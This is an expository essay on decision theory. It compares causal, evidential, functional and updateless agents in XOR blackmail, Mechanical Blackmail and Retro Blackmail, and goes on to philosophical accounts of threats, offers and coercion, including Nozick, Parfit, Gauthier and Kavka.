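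The usual causalist reply is that the owners who received letters did not have equal opportunities. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, imagines an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers will be far richer, but only because of their eye colour, and each of them will have left $1,000 behind. For Wells, wealth is evidence of good decisions only among people who had the same opportunities. Among owners with letters, all the payers have sound houses and all the refusers have infested ones. Among all owners, 10% of the houses in each group have termites, so the fair comparison is between all payers and all refusers, which the refusers win by $900,000.

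This reply is stronger in XOR blackmail than in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor gives one-boxers more money, so causalists have to explain away a real difference in wealth across all players. The termite predictor sends payers letters and gives them nothing else. Isaacs and Levinstein make the same point about John: captives who pay face torture just as often as captives who don't, and end up a dollar or two poorer.

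Wells also built a case in which evidentialists lose money although everyone has the same chances. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has forecast whether you will pay and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and she expects you to pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set it. Once an evidential agent has seen the light, she prefers to pay the $3,000 whether it is on or off. When it is on, for example, paying indicates that the box certainly holds the cheque, while taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice. Because the agent can foresee that she would pay $3,000 after seeing the light, she accepts Wells's offer to skip it for $2,000, takes the box for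 free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed replied in 2020 that this comparison is also unfair. At the first stage, the evidentialist expects to follow EDT later and the causalist expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen and face different decisions. Isaacs and Levinstein, who don't favour EDT, accept the objection. Weatherson doesn't, because it would also undo the argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem the evidentialist expects a full box and the causalist expects an empty one, so their evidence differs there too.

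Weatherson then gives a case that avoids Ahmed's objection. You see how a fair coin lands and announce "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted your strategy tries to guess the coin from your announcement. After heads, everyone says "Up", which pays 40 if the demon guesses right and 400 if he guesses wrong. After tails, an evidential player says "Down", which reliably pays 44, the most she can get at that point. But her announcements reveal the coin, so she never collects the 400, and she averages 42. A player who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT always says "Up", so the demon can't infer the coin from the announcement, and she averages 127.

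Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the prize of 400 were cut to anything below 60, the evidential player would end up richer on average, even though that prize is available only after heads, where the two players act alike. They act differently only after tails. Average wealth therefore shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, and Weatherson argues that someone who judges each choice only by what can still follow from it isn't entitled to appeal to that fact.

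The total for all termite owners is a figure of the same kind. The refusers' advantage comes entirely from owners of sound houses who never get a letter, and an owner who has received one is not in that group. Evidentialists can therefore consistently set the total aside. But the causalist objection to paying doesn't depend on the total, because you are $1,000 better off keeping your money whatever state the house is in. The total matters most to people who think a choice should follow the policy that looked best in advance, including evidentialists who choose their policies before updating on the letter. Weatherson expressly excludes these people from his criticism.

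## Different reasons for refusing the letter

Causal and functional agents both keep their $1,000, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the agents refuse "for very different reasons". The two agents also disagree about how much refusing is worth.

On the causal agent's graph, the termites are upstream of her act. Arrows run from the insects, by way of the letter, to her choice, and none runs back. When she sets her act to "pay", the probability of termites stays where it was. Call that probability *r*, whatever she thinks it is after reading the letter:

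Paying: r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refusing: r × $1,000,000

Paying costs her $1,000 more than refusing, whatever the value of *r*, so she can refuse without working out how likely termites are or how good the predictor is.

The functional agent chooses what her procedure outputs when the input is "letter". Her choice affects both what she would do with a letter and how likely one is to arrive, but not the probability of termites, because the insects neither run her procedure nor predict it. Her costs are therefore the ones we calculated from the prior, and with a 10% prior she expects to gain $900 by refusing, while the causal agent expects to gain $1,000. The $100 difference comes from the infested houses, where the causal agent thinks a payer would lose an extra $1,000 and the functional agent thinks a payer would never have received a letter.

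Isaacs and Levinstein describe CDT and FDT as one formula that differs in what it holds fixed. CDT holds fixed whatever is upstream of the act, and FDT holds fixed whatever is upstream of the decision procedure. Termites are upstream of both the act and the decision procedure, so both theories hold them fixed.

### If she had paid

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that each agent has received the letter, refused to pay, and lost $1,000,000 because she has termites. They then ask her what would have happened if she had paid. The last column adds what an evidential agent supposes when she considers paying.

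| | What happened | Causal agent | Functional agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Termites | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictor | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Loss | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An infallible predictor never sends the letter to someone who has termites and will pay. An agent who has termites and has received the letter must therefore change one of these facts to imagine paying. The evidential agent imagines having no termites, the causal agent imagines that the predictor made a mistake, and the functional agent imagines that the letter was never sent.

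Yudkowsky and Soares find the causal agent's answer odd, because the story stipulates that the predictor doesn't err. The oddity does no harm here, but in Newcomb's problem the same reasoning leads a causal agent who has just received $1,000 to say that she would have got nothing if she had taken one box. Isaacs and Levinstein expect causal theorists to answer that FDT is the one with the wrong counterfactuals. It is certainly strange to hold a letter in your hand and say that it would never have come if you had paid. In his exchange with the anonymous correspondent, published by MIRI, Soares replies that an agent with a fixed program must always imagine things that won't happen, since it considers several acts and will perform only one, so he thinks the dispute is about which impossible cases to imagine.

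The functional agent's column is also awkward because, by her own reckoning, refusing has saved her nothing in the world she is in. She would still have lost $1,000,000 if she had paid, and her $900 gain comes from worlds where no letter arrives. If she updated on the letter and remembered that she is a refuser, she would conclude that she certainly had termites. Paying and refusing would then both cost her $1,000,000, and she would have no reason to prefer refusing. Her refusal, unlike the causal agent's, therefore depends on not updating on the letter.

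Soares's correspondent raised a related worry, that never paying is the best strategy at the outset but paying is best once you have a letter. Soares disagrees, arguing that paying just wastes $1,000 whatever you have learned, which a causal agent could also say. But he also has the agent compare the two policies using her prior, even after she has received the letter, which is how a functional agent reasons.

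Soares then explains why a refuser should care about a case that never happens to her, in which her house is sound and she gets a letter. He says that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". The predictor has to imagine that case to make a forecast, and what the refuser would do in it determines whether the predictor can write to her when her house is sound.

### Evidence without updating

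An agent can also use ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT requires, but choose her policy before updating on the letter. She calculates her expected loss conditional on each policy. Before any letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about whether her house has termites, so the probability is 10% either way. Her average losses are the same as before, $100,900 for paying and $100,000 for refusing, so she refuses without using a causal graph.

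| | Updates on the letter, then picks an act | Picks a policy from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Pays | Refuses |
| Intervention on a graph | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the agent in the top left, who combines conditional probability with updating, pays and loses money. Either is harmless here without the other. Whether she would pay and whether she has termites are independent, but the letter depends on both, so updating on it connects them. Suppose a college admits only people who are good at maths or good at sport. Among its students, those who are bad at maths must be good at sport, even if the two talents are unrelated in the population. An evidential agent who pays after receiving the letter is like a student there who gives up maths in the hope that this will be evidence that she is good at sport.

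In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) also thinks that updating is the root cause, and writes that UDT, not CDT, resolves XOR blackmail correctly. Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of the agent in the situation the agent really faces, but the letter-writer runs a copy with a fake input, because she has to see how the agent would respond to a letter she may never send. Demski says an agent who knows this should either reason updatelessly or doubt its senses.

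The idea of doubting your senses appears in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017). If a predictor simulates you to learn what you will do, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. Treutlein says this uncertainty makes the reasoning of the standard theories "more updateless".

But it may not stop an evidential agent from paying. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which you read a letter, and you care only about the real house. A payer with a sound house then reads the letter twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, while a payer with termites reads it only in the simulation. For refusers it is the reverse. With a 10% prior, 100 payers produce 190 readings, 10 of them by people with termites, and 100 refusers produce 110 readings, 20 of them by people with termites. If you treat yourself as equally likely to be any of these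 readers, your probability of termites is 5.3% if you pay and 18.2% if you refuse, so you still pay. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the minority view that came up in John's case, you learn only that some version of you has read a letter, which was bound to happen. The probability of termites then stays at 10% whether or not you pay, so you refuse.

A causal agent gains a second reason to refuse. If she is the simulation, her act causes the forecast. Paying would then cause her real self to receive the letter and lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

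### A common cause

So far, being a payer has been evidence about termites only once a letter arrives. Suppose instead that it is evidence even before then, because old timber houses attract termites and people who grew up in one and still live there tend to be stubborn about money. In this population, 8% of payers and 12% of refusers have termites. The predictor works as before.

The evidential agent who chooses her policy from the prior now calculates:

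Paying: 0.08 × $1,000,000 + 0.92 × $1,000 = $80,920

Refusing: 0.12 × $1,000,000 = $120,000

She adopts a policy of paying, although paying does no more for her house than it did before. She is managing the news again, this time about her upbringing. Even a weak correlation is enough to make her pay. If 8% of payers have termites, she pays if more than about 8.1% of refusers do.

The functional agent still refuses. She treats the link between stubbornness and termites like the matching pink cases of the two calculators, as a correlation that wouldn't hold if her output changed. She therefore uses the same probability of termites for both policies, and if that probability is 10%, the policy of paying costs her an extra $900 on average. The causal agent refuses for the same reason as before.

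Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from common causes by asking what a causal agent would bind herself to in advance. She would bind herself to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her, because this causes the predictor to fill the box. They contrast this with the smoking lesion, an old thought experiment in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. She wouldn't bind herself to give up smoking, because doing so wouldn't remove the lesion. She also wouldn't bind herself to pay the termite predictor in either version of the story.

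How much this counts against the updateless evidentialist depends on whether the correlation would apply to her. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the smoking lesion problem. They point out that if everyone reasoned evidentially, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. Likewise, if every owner were an updateless evidentialist, they would all pay, and there would be no refusers to compare them with. The figures of 8% and 12% have to come from people who decide in some other way, and she needs a reason to think they hold for her too.

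If she also knows where she grew up, her policy gives her no further evidence about her house, and she can refuse. The tickle defence fails against an infallible letter-writer, but it works here because the common cause acts before she deliberates and doesn't track what she decides. An updateless agent has to be careful with this defence, because she knows her childhood home by observation and her prior may not include it. But if she would choose the same policy wherever she had grown up, her choice is no evidence about her upbringing. The variant causes trouble only if her upbringing shaped her prior or the procedure she uses to choose a policy.

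*Is EDT correct?* looks for a clean example of this kind, in which a logical fact is upstream of both an agent's decision and something that ought to be unrelated. It considers a law of physics that affects both whether the agent chews gum and how many planets there are, then rejects it. The variant separates updateless EDT from FDT, but only for an agent with an odd kind of ignorance about itself.

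### Learning what causes what

The causal agent's refusal depends on a causal graph that the storyteller gives her. Demski considered what happens when an agent has to learn the causal structure itself.

Demski's agents use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so a program can use the method to forecast its own choices. Both agents also explore, which means that on a small fraction of occasions they take an act whatever its expected utility. They can't tell in advance which occasions these will be. The evidential version scores an act by the utility it expects given that it takes the act, while the causal version uses the utility it expects given that it takes the act *while exploring*. This condition is meant to work like randomisation in a drug trial, because an act chosen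 at random should have no hidden cause in common with its outcome.

Demski analyzes the causal version over many rounds of XOR blackmail. A disaster strikes in 1% of rounds, and a researcher who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response demands half of what the disaster would cost. He proves that the agent learns to pay whenever it gets a letter, except in rounds when it explores.

To see why, take 10,000 rounds in which the agent would explore by paying and 10,000 in which it would explore by refusing, with 100 disasters in each group:

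| | Would explore by paying | Would explore by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters in all rounds | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Letters | 9,900 | 100 |
| Disasters in rounds with a letter | 0 of 9,900 | 100 of 100 |

Across all 20,000 rounds, disasters are equally common whatever the agent would do. But the agent has updated on having a letter, so it looks only at the bottom row, where paying seems to prevent disaster every time. The trial isn't properly randomised, because the researcher foresees how each exploration will turn out and uses this to decide which rounds enter the data. Although the agent is called causal, it conditions on its act after updating on the letter, which puts it in the top left of the earlier table.

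Demski also found that, surprisingly, the evidential version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows no more about its choice than it does, because its knowledge of its own policy screens off its act from the forecast. He added, without proof, that both versions take one box and pay the letter-writer when the predictor is perfect, but take both boxes and refuse to pay when the predictor is fallible.

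He connects this behaviour with a rule he calls the *law of logical causality*. Under this rule, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning about the event would change the probability it gives to that act. The idea is that an agent who knows its own policy has already accounted for whatever shaped its decision, so only something that carries further information about the act itself, such as a perfect forecast, could still change that probability.

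The rule gives a sensible answer for Newcomb's perfect predictor, if you favour one-boxing, but a terrible one for the letter. Once you hold a letter from an infallible predictor, you can infer that you will refuse if you learn that you have termites, and that you will pay if you learn that you have none. The rule therefore requires you to treat the termites as an effect of your choice, so a causal agent who follows it will believe that paying gets rid of termites, and will pay.

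Demski later noticed that agents of this kind can also refuse for a reason he calls "absolutely terrible". This can happen when they explore by doing something else whenever they are too sure of what they are about to do, and disasters are much rarer than exploration. If such an agent paid at all often, nearly every letter would come in a round in which it was going to pay. On seeing a letter, it would become almost certain that it was about to pay, so the exploration rule would make it refuse. The researcher foresees this and rarely sends a letter.

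A causal theorist can fairly say that none of this refutes CDT, which tells you what to do given your beliefs about causes, not how to form them. Demski himself says that his agents don't look like very good implementations of the two theories. But the example does show how much the standard solution depends on the causal graph. An owner who already knows that paying doesn't affect the insects will refuse, while an agent that has to learn this by experimenting with letters will conclude the opposite unless it also counts the rounds in which no letter came.

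Standard learning methods don't handle repeated XOR blackmail well. A comment on the forum post *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist?* points out that the problem doesn't fit the causal structure these methods assume, in which the world responds to what the agent has already done. The letter instead depends on what the agent would do next.

Experience also won't necessarily correct an agent that starts with the wrong view. In his 2018 post, Demski proposes that a learning agent's expectations about its acts should leave no room for systematic correction, but he concedes that this constrains only its expectations about acts it keeps taking. A causal agent that always refuses and an evidential agent that always pays can both forecast their own results accurately without ever collecting evidence about the act each avoids.

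## Threats where paying does avert the harm

A causal agent refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter because paying can't affect whether she has termites. That reason doesn't apply when an extortionist threatens a harm that depends on whether she pays.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of this kind, Counterfactual Blackmail, in the same paper that introduced the stock-trading version of XOR blackmail. As in that version, the victim is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher with its source code can predict it perfectly. This time the researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day and then activates unless the system has paid $100 million. She hates risk, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.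 She then sends a message proving that the virus is out and demanding the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story with smaller sums and call it Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both of you. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of you $1,000,000, unless you wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program if and only if she predicts you would pay on receiving her letter.

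The program makes her threat believable by removing her option to drop the matter if you resist. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) models a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg observes that threats are inherently implausible because punishing usually harms the threatener or is irrational for her. If you resisted an ordinary blackmailer whose secret would ruin her too, she would do better to drop the matter, so you could call her bluff.

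### Once the letter has arrived

Suppose you have received the blackmailer's letter and the program is running. The theories then compare these losses:

| | Loss if you pay | Loss if you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Evidential agent | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Functional or updateless agent | $1,000 | $0 |

Both agents pay, the causal agent because her payment will stop the program and the evidential agent because her payment is evidence that the program will stop. As with the termite letter, the evidential agent can evaluate refusing only if she gives it a probability above zero.

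The functional agent considers what would happen if her procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" on the input "letter". If it returned "pay", the blackmailer would almost certainly run the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", she would lose $1,000,000 if blackmailed, but the blackmailer would almost certainly leave her alone. She therefore refuses. An updateless agent gets the same result by comparing the two policies from its prior. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a policy of paying costs $100 million and one of refusing costs nothing.

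A known refuser benefits more here than in the termite case, because she avoids the harm as well as the demand. But she also takes a risk that the termite owner doesn't. If someone threatens her anyway, by mistake or as a matter of routine, refusing costs her $1,000,000.

Evidential and causal agents can foresee all this. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both would pay for a binding commitment to refuse, which would be worth up to $1,000 to them if they expected this blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal agent asked to build a system that might face Counterfactual Blackmail would build one that refuses. Yet the same agent would pay if it were the victim and the virus had already been released.

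### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI system that can edit its own code can't, in general, solve the problem by rewriting itself as a refuser before anyone threatens it. If that worked in general, programmers could start with a flawed decision theory and leave the system to repair it.

They first show that whether a causal agent will rewrite itself depends on when it gets the chance. Suppose the agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. But if its only chance comes after the copying, it won't rewrite itself, because the change would no longer affect the copy.

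The agent wants the same things at both times, but the facts it treats as fixed have changed. If left to improve itself, it would adopt a rule that works well against predictors who study it after the rewrite but badly against those who studied it before. A comment on the forum post *Can you control the past* uses the nickname "Son-of-CDT" for this rule and points out that it still neglects correlations from before the rewrite.

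Retro Blackmail exploits that flaw. The virus and the sums are those of Counterfactual Blackmail, but the events now happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the system's original source code.
2. The system, which knows the situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.
3. The researcher, who knows about that chance, predicts from the original code whether the system will take it and whether it will pay.
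4. She releases the virus only if she is confident of being paid.

A system that would take the chance is safe, because the researcher can work out from the original code that it would become a refuser. But a causal agent doesn't take it. It thinks of the researcher as studying a copy, whose choice its own rewrite cannot cause. That leaves two possibilities:

| What the copy does | Loss if you keep your code | Loss if you rewrite it |
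|---|---|---|
| Rewrites itself | $0 | $0 |
| Keeps its code | $100 million | $150 million |

If the copy rewrites itself, the researcher will hold back the virus whatever the system does. If the copy keeps its code, the researcher will release the virus, and the system would rather be able to pay. In this table, rewriting never helps and sometimes costs an extra $50 million, so the system doesn't rewrite itself.

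The system might even pay to avoid the rewrite. If it gives probability *c* to the copy keeping its code, avoiding the rewrite is worth *c* × $50 million to it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, depending on how the causal graph is drawn, *c* can consistently be 1, in which case the system would pay $49 million. It would then pay the researcher as well, losing $149 million in total. Its belief about the copy would be correct, since the copy reasons the same way and also keeps its code.

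An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help the system. Even if nobody has stolen the code yet, the system knows that a future blackmailer could work from the original version, which no later rewrite can alter. Choosing policies from the prior doesn't help a causal agent either if it ignores the logical link between itself and the copy. The functional agent takes that link into account. If its procedure returns "rewrite", so does the copy's, and the researcher leaves it alone. It doesn't need the rewrite, though, because it would refuse to pay anyway.

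Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons, but an evidential agent does well at this step. The researcher hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus, so the agent treats rewriting itself as strong evidence that she will have foreseen the rewrite and will hold back. It therefore rewrites itself, loses nothing, and ends up with $100 million more than the causal agent.

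The argument against leaving the repair to the system depends on the researcher predicting the rewrite instead of seeing it. If the system could show her its new code before she decided, rewriting would cause her to hold back, and a causal agent would do it at once. The system is therefore vulnerable only to people who hold an old copy and don't check the current one. Within those limits the argument is strong, because the system is applying its own standard of a good choice, under which the rewrite is worthless or harmful, and more intelligence wouldn't change that. Anyone who wants a system without this weakness has to address it before the first version exists. Even a causal theorist would agree to do so at that stage, since writing the original code causes whatever the researcher later finds in it.

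The three problems compare as follows:

| | XOR blackmail | Mechanical Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and possible loss | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | $100 million and $150 million |
| What paying changes | Nothing about the termites | It stops the program | It stops the virus |
| What the policy changes | Which houses get a letter | Whether the blackmailer runs the program | Whether the researcher releases the virus, but a causal agent doesn't count this |
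| Who pays | Evidential agents | Evidential and causal agents | Causal agents, even if they choose policies from the prior |
| Who refuses | Causal, functional and updateless agents | Functional and updateless agents | Functional and updateless agents, and evidential agents who can rewrite themselves in time |

### Threats, offers and warnings

A policy of never paying blackmailers is useful only if you can tell who is a blackmailer. Otherwise, you may give in to extortion or turn down good bargains.

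In 1969, the year he published Newcomb's problem, Robert Nozick also published "Coercion", an essay that shaped most later work on the subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his conditions, one person coerces another if he aims to stop her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive, and she then refrains, partly to make that consequence less likely. In extortion, he aims to stop her from keeping her money.

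On Nozick's account, coercion has to succeed, so a victim who refuses has not been coerced. A refusal policy therefore needs a test for the proposal itself, whatever the victim then does. This is difficult because threats and offers have the same form. In the encyclopedia's example, either a robber or a pharmaceutical company could say "Your money or your life". To tell a threat from an offer, you have to compare the proposal with a *baseline*, which is how things would have gone for you otherwise.

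*Coercive Offers* reports a precise version of the test, which the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed in 1975. You compare the value to you of complying, the value of not complying, and the value of what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal. Here are some examples, with the no-proposal baseline set at zero:

| Proposal | Comply | Don't comply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday worth $1,500 to you, for $1,000 | +$500 | $0 | Offer |
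| Mechanical Blackmail | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Threat |
| A $5,000 bribe if you cooperate, $50,000 of damage to your home if you don't | +$5,000 | −$50,000 | Both, or a "throffer" |
| The termite letter | −$1,000 | $0 | None of these |

In an offer, complying makes you better off than the baseline and not complying leaves you where you were. In a threat, complying makes you worse off than the baseline and not complying makes you even worse off. *Coercive Offers* objects that this definition of an offer is too narrow, because someone can offer you a deal that would make you worse off. With that correction, the termite letter looks most like a very bad offer, in which you pay $1,000 and get nothing. An evidential agent who has received the letter would fill in the last row differently, which is why she is tempted to accept.

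A warning can also describe something worse than your baseline. Suppose a neighbour says that he will sell his house if you open a bar next door, and you would hate to lose him. If he would sell for his own peace and quiet, he is telling you what will happen, and your reputation for ignoring such remarks won't keep him there. A threat, in the sense that matters for a refusal policy, is a conditional commitment to harm the target that the threatener makes only because he expects the target to give in. As Ellsberg observed, carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which is a rough sign that something is a threat. But an arsonist who would enjoy burning down your shop, and will leave it alone for $10,000, is also an extortionist in the ordinary sense, and he would burn down the shop even if you were known to refuse.

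### Which baseline?

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and he saw that the two can differ. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person, and "threat" is surely the better description. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient would prefer.

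Later philosophers proposed other baselines. Michael Gorr thought that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should always matter. The encyclopedia objects that, on this view, an electric company would be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is coercive only if it would leave you worse off than you *ought* to be, which often means violating your rights, and gives you no reasonable choice but to give in. His test handles the slave owner case well, but makes it hard to see how coercion by the police could ever be justified.

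According to an ethics handout also called *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt replied to Nozick that a proposal should be compared with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened, rather than with what is normal. He pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they were used to being, yet has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt made an exception for a proposer who has you in his power because you badly need something, you can't readily get it elsewhere, and he demands an unfair price for it. Withholding it then counts as a threat.

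Parfit's driver is a good case for comparing these baselines. She finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000.

| Baseline | What happens without her demand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What drivers like her usually do | She drives past and you die | Offer |
| What she ought to do | She rescues you for nothing | Threat |
| What would happen if she had never come | You die | Offer, or a threat if $1,000 is an unfair price |

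The driver is the same in every row. If you refused everything that counted as a threat under the moral baseline, you would die in the desert. A functional agent pays her, because this driver leaves behind anyone she expects not to pay.

Suppose the driver caused the emergency by disabling your car. The philosopher David Zimmerman discussed a similar case, in which an employer offers a starving islander very low wages and stops anyone from building a boat to leave. He argued that the baseline should exclude the proposer's interference. By that standard the driver is now threatening you, because without her you would have driven home. If she disables only the cars of people she expects to pay, the functional agent also treats her proposal as a threat and refuses to pay, because she would not have disabled the car of someone she knew would refuse.

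In both versions, the functional agent's choice depends on what this particular driver would do if she knew the agent wouldn't pay, which may differ from what drivers usually do and from what she ought to do. Paying is worthwhile if she wouldn't rescue the agent for free, even if she ought to. The agent can safely refuse if she would relent at the last moment and take it anyway.

Contributors to forum discussions of blackmail have turned this idea into a definition. You are facing extortion if you would do better by being known to refuse, and trade if you would do better by being known to accept. The definition does not require saying what is normal, but the result depends on exactly what you would be known to refuse. Suppose a vase is worth $200 to you and $100 to its owner, who asks for $190. If he knew that you would never pay more than $110, he would sell it for that, and you would be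 $80 better off. By that comparison, ordinary haggling is extortion. To get the sensible answer, that this is trade, you have to compare buying at $190 with being known never to buy from him at all, which would cost you the $10 you gain from the purchase.

Even then, the definition covers some acts few people would call extortion. Suppose a dealer buys the last $50 ticket to a concert because he knows you will pay him $90 for it. If he had known you never bought from dealers, he would have left the ticket for you to buy at $50. He has left you worse off only because he expects you to pay, but he hasn't broken any rule or committed himself to harming you. An agent that compares policies will refuse to buy from him if that policy keeps him from buying the ticket. It can do this without deciding whether he is an extortionist, but it still has to know what he would have done had he expected a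 refusal, and he has good reason to mislead it about that.

In some cases there may be no fact about who is threatening whom. The forum post *Semi open thread blackmail* describes two siblings whose mother is trapped in the desert and will die unless one of them stays to shade her. One plans to leave for a pleasant life on Olympus, but the other slips away first, knowing that the sibling left behind will feel forced to stay. The sibling who stays has lost a great deal compared with the plan to leave, but nothing compared with being an only child. The post also covers the case where both siblings have exactly the same preferences. If each was hoping to go, taking either one's hopes as the baseline makes the other the blackmailer. Each would gain from being known to leave no matter what, but if both were like that, their mother would die.

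## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has been made?

A functional agent refuses in Mechanical Blackmail because a blackmailer who foresaw her refusal would have left her alone. But once she has the letter, the program is already running, and paying $1,000 will stop it. Many philosophers agree that it is useful to be known as someone who refuses, but still think that refusing at this point is a mistake.

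### A dollar to avoid ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is thinking of blackmailing him. If he refuses and exposes her, everyone learns about both the blackmail and the indiscretion, which hurts them both. Paying hush money would hurt him less, and Stormy knows this, so she has reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her however much it hurt him, she would leave him alone.

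According to Schwarz, Donald would be better off if he were irrational and Stormy knew it. Decision theorists have long accepted that such situations exist. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to conclude that the profitable disposition must produce rational choices.

Schwarz then lowers the price. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. You are certain that you will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't deter anyone else. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so even a committed refuser can be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. An agent following functional decision theory refuses because refusers seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that avoiding blackmail isn't one of the available options.

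He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He also disputes the claim that functional agents do better, because it depends on whom you count. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Over whole lifetimes, refusers may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. The result also depended on whom you counted in the termite case, but there the people who got the letter and paid would have had sound houses anyway. A blackmail victim who pays prevents the harm, so the evidentialist's comparison among victims has causal support here.

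Schwarz thinks the lifetime count makes sense for an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. Even so, he would not necessarily build a functional agent, but would give a causal agent different desires. If Donald is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than submit to Stormy, exposing her gets him what he wants, so it is the right choice under CDT. A commenter objects that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, since you can rescue almost any decision theory by changing what the agent wants. Pride is also a problem when you act for someone else, because a negotiator who enjoys defying extortionists will defy them even when his client would be better off paying.

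### The coconut and the toxin

Philosophers debated this question long before FDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that you should adopt whichever dispositions benefit you most, and that a choice is rational if it expresses such a disposition. Derek Parfit had attacked an earlier version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In Parfit's story, you share a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats, and each of you can see what the other is disposed to do. He has a bomb that would destroy the island, and he makes you work for him by threatening to set it off. You free yourself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which includes convincing yourself that it is rational to ignore them. He sees the change and stops threatening you. Then one day he forgets that you have changed and, out of habit, threatens to blow up the island unless you give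 him a coconut you have picked. You refuse, and he sets off the bomb, killing you both.

Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to keep the coconut. He called such cases rational irrationality. Believing that ignoring threats is rational was useful, he argued, but that didn't make the belief true. He made the same point with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens your family and you take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational, so that his threats can't move you. It is rational to take the drug even though what you do under its influence is irrational.

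Gauthier later accepted a limit. As *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a blog post defending FDT, describes his view, you may rationally abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never made one. The limit works differently for promises and for threats:

| Situation | If you keep the commitment | If you had never made one | Gauthier's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
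| You have reached the city with Parfit's driver | You are alive and $1,000 poorer | You died in the desert | Pay her |
| You see two full transparent boxes | $1,000,000 | Probably $1,000 | Take box B alone |
| You hold the letter in Mechanical Blackmail | You lose $1,000,000 | You lose $1,000 | Pay the blackmailer |

A commitment to refuse applies only once someone threatens you, and in a one-off case, keeping it then leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. A blackmailer who knows that you follow Gauthier's rule can therefore ignore your commitment. With the limit in place, Gauthier's view justifies paying the driver but doesn't protect you from this blackmailer.

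Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, suggests that you might not even be able to form the commitment. A billionaire will give you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. If a brain scanner confirms your intention, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin. Kavka concluded that you can't sincerely intend to drink it, because you can see tonight that you will have no reason to drink it tomorrow.

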